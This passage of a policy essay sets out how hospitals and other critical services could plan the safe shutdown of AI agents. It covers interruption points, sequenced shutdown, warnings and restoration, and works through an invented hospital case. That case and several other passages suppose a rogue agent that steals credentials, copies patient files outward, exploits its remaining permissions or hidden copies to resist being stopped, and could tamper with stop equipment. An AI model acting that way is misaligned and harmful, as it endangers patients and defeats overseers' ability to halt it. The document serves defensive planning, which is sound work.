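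In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe exercises they ran with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, participants had trouble deciding whether they faced an emergency, and they spent time debating this instead of responding. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first.

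These exercises dealt with misuse, not a rogue AI, but one finding applies directly to dependents. Participants thought it was more useful to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical information than to warn the public broadly or say nothing. In a shutdown, this could mean telling a hospital which system will stop, when, and what to use instead.

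## What should a shutdown plan contain?

Current AI law offers hospitals, banks and towns little help in preparing for a shutdown. Hospitals' plans for computer failures and chemical plants' procedures for stopping safely are better guides. In both, people do most of the work before an emergency.

### Finding dependents and setting a minimum service

Planners should start with the jobs an AI does rather than the software. For each job, they can ask who would be harmed if it stopped, which other systems use its results, and which companies run the parts it depends on. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that local emergency managers also learn where organisations in their area use AI, much as they already track sites with hazardous materials. They might then spot that two hospitals and the ambulance service all rely on the same model, which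 none of those organisations could see alone.

For each job, the plan should then set the minimum service that must continue and the longest tolerable outage. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert on cybersecurity in healthcare* (2023), from the body that accredits most US hospitals, advises hospitals to decide which services they must keep running safely through a long outage, and to form a committee to plan for it. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a US government guide to failures of electronic health records, says the planning team should include practising clinicians. They are more likely than engineers to know which test results a ward needs within minutes and which can wait until evening.

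The tolerable outage determines how quickly a fallback must start, but planners also have to decide how long it must last. A fallback that relies on nurses working double shifts, for example, may not last a week. In a notice from the American Hospital Association (2023), its cybersecurity adviser John Riggi calls for procedures that can maintain "clinical continuity" for up to four weeks. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why hospitals should prepare for a month of downtime after cyberattack* reports his explanation that critical systems often take three to four weeks to restore. These figures come from experience with cyberattacks, and a hospital might replace a rogue AI much sooner if another model is ready, or much later if engineers have to search every machine for hidden copies.

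### Deciding who can stop what

Planners can also use the list of dependents to rank containment measures in advance by the harm each would cause. Gruetzemacher suggests, as a rough threshold, that the damage from an incident should be about as large as the damage a class of measure would cause before officials use it. Officials would also need to consider how likely the incident is to cause that damage.

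The plan should also name the person who can carry out each measure. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. He argues that a single interruption plan should bind all these companies before anyone deploys the agent. The plan should include a way to check that a stop order is genuine, and the agent should have no control over that check. Someone must also confirm that the agent has stopped, which EU law doesn't require anyone to do.

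Local officials may not have this information. Jackson points out that firefighters may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but cutting it to a data centre that might house a troublesome AI would be far more complicated. He warns that unless responders and AI companies have prepared together, working out what to shut down "could be impossible on any disaster-relevant timeline". He recommends that data centres develop ways to find and stop one customer's AI without closing the whole site.

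### Why the order of shutdown matters

Stopping a chemical plant can be more dangerous than running it, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. If the cooling stops before the reaction does, for example, the reaction can run away and cause the explosion or toxic release that the operator wanted to prevent. Plants therefore use what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown, in which trained operators and automatic equipment shut the process down in a set order until it reaches a defined safe state.

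Industrial plants have several layers of protection. An operator responds to the first alarm. If conditions still cross a set limit, sensors trigger valves that shut the process down automatically, and if that fails, relief valves and physical barriers limit the damage. Plants are commonly designed to move towards a safe state if they lose power or a signal. But attackers can also target the safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent shouldn't have access to the equipment that would stop it, because it could tamper with that equipment too.

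A shutdown plan should also specify who can order a shutdown. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A hospital could adopt a similar rule for its AI systems, so that a nurse who notices strange drug orders can recommend a shutdown and a manager on the same shift can order it.

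### A safe state for an AI agent

An AI agent leaves unfinished work when it stops, such as scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems haven't carried out. If an engineer cuts off one of its tools, the program that runs the agent may try another. Cutting the power doesn't cancel orders already placed elsewhere, and it may corrupt the logs of those orders.

An agent that shows no activity may therefore still be unsafe. A sensible test is whether the agent can no longer issue instructions, whether a person has finished, cancelled or taken over every pending task, and whether someone has checked if any instructions already sent could still hurt people. By then, the people who depend on the agent should also have at least their minimum service.

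If an agent has malfunctioned but isn't resisting, engineers can save its logs and task list, block new tasks, give staff time to deal with the old ones, and then shut it down. A rogue agent might notice that it is losing its permissions and use the ones it has left, so engineers should revoke all of its access at once and sort out the unfinished tasks afterwards, although this is harder on the people waiting for them.

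Perez proposes a law that would make a sudden stop less harmful by requiring a delay, for certain actions, between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a deleted file would stay recoverable for a time. Staff could then cancel a harmful instruction after the agent had sent it. He would make exceptions where the delay itself is dangerous, presumably including when a patient urgently needs a drug.

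### Warning people and checking on them

Warnings have to reach people without using anything the shutdown will disable. ONC recommends that hospitals communicate during an outage through channels that don't depend on the computers running their records system. Hospitals could use radios, a loudspeaker or a person walking from ward to ward. Staff need to know what will stop, when, and what to use instead. If the AI can read ordinary messages, managers should tell key staff in person first and warn everyone else when the shutdown begins.

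Registers and automatic messages missed many medically vulnerable people in California's power shutoffs, so the plan should have someone phone or visit those at greatest risk until they respond. The order should depend on how soon each person would be in danger. Someone at home whose ventilator battery lasts two hours should be contacted before someone whose battery lasts eight, even if the second person is more seriously ill.

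### Restoring service and reviewing the shutdown

Restoration should begin only after engineers have removed the threat or isolated it well enough that restarting one system can't release it. For power systems, Gruetzemacher suggests that a restart after an emergency shutdown should require physical authentication under dual control, so that no one can do it alone. A hospital could apply the same rule to an AI that gives drug orders.

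Staff would also need to correct the records. Jackson expects that recovery from an AI failure at a power company may involve clearing "information debris" from its management systems instead of fallen trees from its lines. Hospital staff would have to find false entries and copy in the notes they made on paper. ONC recommends procedures for identifying patients correctly before, during and after an outage, and for restarting the exchange of data between systems in an orderly way. Without such procedures, a drug order waiting when the computers stopped could go through hours later, after a nurse had already given the drug from a paper order.

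As long as the fallbacks are working, the jobs where a person can easily catch a mistake should return first. If a fallback is failing, the most urgent job may have to return sooner, under close supervision.

ONC also recommends an in-depth review of any unexpected outage that lasts more than 24 hours. That threshold is too high for an AI that patients can go without for only a few minutes. A review should follow whenever a service falls below its minimum for longer than its tolerable outage. Reviewers should look for people who were harmed but didn't complain, and pass their names to whoever handles compensation. The plan should specify who will make the first payments, so that families don't have to wait while the developer, the hospital and the government argue over who was at fault.

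### A hypothetical hospital with six hours to prepare

This example and its numbers are invented. A group of five hospitals uses one AI agent for three jobs. The agent ranks patients by urgency when they arrive at the emergency departments. It sends drug orders to the pharmacy and to the bedside pumps that deliver some drugs. It also writes discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital.

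At noon, engineers discover that the agent has stolen an administrator's password and is copying patient files to an outside server. They have found no harmful drug orders but can't rule them out. The health ministry orders the group to shut the agent down within six hours.

| Job | Tolerable outage | Minimum service | Fallback | When the agent stops doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | 24 hours | Family doctors learn of new or changed drugs | One-page handwritten summary | First, at 12:15 p.m. |
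| Triage | 5 minutes | A nurse checks every arrival for life-threatening problems | Senior nurse with a printed chart | Second, at 1 p.m. |
| Drug orders | 30 minutes for urgent drugs | Patients get urgent drugs at the right dose | Paper orders that a pharmacist checks | Last, ward by ward from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. |

The plan removes the agent's most dangerous abilities before stopping any of its jobs. Engineers immediately cancel the stolen password and cut the agent's outside connection, and nobody carries out a new drug order until a doctor or pharmacist has approved it. The main risk of taking six hours is that the agent might notice, but it can now do much less harm.

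Triage can tolerate less downtime than any other job, but it isn't the last to be handed over. It leaves very little unfinished work, so nurses can take over as soon as they reach the desks. To avoid a gap, they assess patients alongside the agent for a few minutes before it stops.

Drug orders take longer because the agent has already scheduled doses for 1,200 inpatients. A pharmacist needs about three minutes to compare one patient's orders with pharmacy records that the agent can't edit. Checking every patient therefore takes 60 hours of work, or three hours for 20 pharmacists. They start on a quiet ward so they can fix any problems with the paper system before intensive care starts using it. At 5 p.m. engineers revoke the agent's remaining access, save its logs and shut it down, which leaves an hour to check that it isn't running anywhere else.

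After engineers have removed the threat and tested a replacement, the hospital uses it first for discharge letters, because a doctor can read each one before it goes out. Triage comes next, with a nurse making the final decision. Drug orders come last, once staff have entered all the paper orders into the computer.

### The same hospital with ten minutes

If the ministry allows only ten minutes, the agent has to stop all three jobs at once. Each pharmacist can check three patients before the deadline, so the 20 of them can check 60 of the 1,200. Checking the other 1,140 will take nearly three more hours, and until then nurses will have to work from unchecked lists. The hospitals therefore need a printed list, updated every shift, of the patients for whom a wrong or missed dose would be most dangerous, so that the pharmacists can check them first.

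As with a chemical plant, switching off all the bedside pumps would stop the agent from changing a dose, but it would also cut off drugs that are keeping some patients alive. A safer plan is to disconnect the pumps from the agent and leave them running while nurses check each one against a printed prescription. This works only if the pumps can run without the agent and nurses can adjust them by hand. Perez would require equipment controlled by an agent to have a clearly marked manual control that lets anyone present stop it safely without a password. Nurses would also need a way to keep a pump running.

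The triage nurses now have to reach their desks within five minutes, so every department needs one on each shift rather than on call at home. Ambulances could go to other hospitals for the first hour, provided those hospitals don't use the same agent. The plan for discharge letters hardly changes, since a patient going home with a new drug can wait for a handwritten summary. Engineers have no time to copy the logs, so the hospitals must already be saving copies elsewhere.

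However, the ministry may not need everything to stop in ten minutes. If it mainly fears that the agent will escape the hospitals' network, it could order them to cut the outside connection in ten minutes and finish the shutdown in six hours. Cutting the connection would help much less if copies of the agent were already running elsewhere. If the ministry fears that the agent will tamper with drug orders, the hospitals could stop it from placing them immediately while nurses take over triage. Officials can quickly decide what to stop first only if the hospitals have already listed the agent's jobs and connections separately.

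### Making preparation a legal duty

Under Perez's proposal, hospitals, banks and utilities would have a duty to the people they serve to maintain a minimum service. The authority that can order a shutdown would also need a plan for working without the systems it might stop, because the order could cut off its own communications.

The duty would extend existing U.S. continuity rules. For hospitals, Perez cites the HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health information and requires an emergency plan. For power companies, he cites two grid reliability standards, CIP-008 on responding to cyber incidents and CIP-009 on recovering from them. Bank examiners use a business continuity handbook from the FFIEC, a group of federal regulators. These rules set recovery targets, so regulators could also require proof that the minimum service works with the AI switched off.

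Hospitals could build on their accreditation standards too. Quarles' *Joint Commission Issues Sentinel Event Alert on Cybersecurity in Health Care*, a law firm's summary, lists requirements for a hazard analysis, a continuity plan, a disaster recovery plan and staff training. A hospital could add the loss of its AI to each of these without writing a separate plan. It could also adapt ONC's 13 recommended practices for contingency planning, which were written for the loss of health records. According to ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025), the agency has added AI to a different guide, on hospital management's responsibilities.

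### Cost, idle staff and plans on paper

Keeping a fallback ready can be expensive. In the hypothetical hospital group, staffing each of five desks with one triage nurse around the clock takes 840 hours a week, or 21 full-time jobs. Paying 21 nurses to wait for an emergency would be wasteful, and the money might save more lives on a crowded ward.

A shutdown plan costs less if it sets the minimum service separately for each sector and job. A bank may need to keep payments working but not loan advice, and the hospitals can spend almost nothing on a fallback for discharge letters. Triage nurses can do other work until they are needed, provided they can drop it at once. This arrangement costs little for a one-day outage, but over four weeks the other work would suffer, so the hospital group would also need an agreement with a staffing agency or neighbouring hospitals.

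Jackson recommends keeping manual and older systems, though he acknowledges they may be inefficient and costly to maintain. He argues that AI should be judged by its benefits minus the cost of its failures. For comparison, he cites estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike failure cost US firms more than $5 billion. His argument supports spending something on fallbacks, but a hospital couldn't use it to work out how much.

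Jackson also gives a reason companies may spend too little on preparation if the choice is left to them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that businesses wouldn't pay to protect themselves if a less careful business could still pass its problems on to them. He expects the same with AI. A legal duty to prepare would reassure a hospital that the laboratory it depends on had prepared too.

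The most serious objection is that institutions might write a plan and never make sure it works. ONC recommends training and testing staff, but hospitals score themselves on its checklist. People may also fail to follow a clear rule. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. Drills should therefore test whether a manager will order a shutdown on incomplete evidence, as well as whether staff can find the paper forms.

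An inspector could choose a job and a shift without notice, ask staff to start the fallback while the AI keeps running in the background, and time them. If nurses took 12 minutes to start triage without the AI and the longest tolerable outage was five minutes, the hospital would have to station someone closer to the desk or stop relying on the AI for triage.
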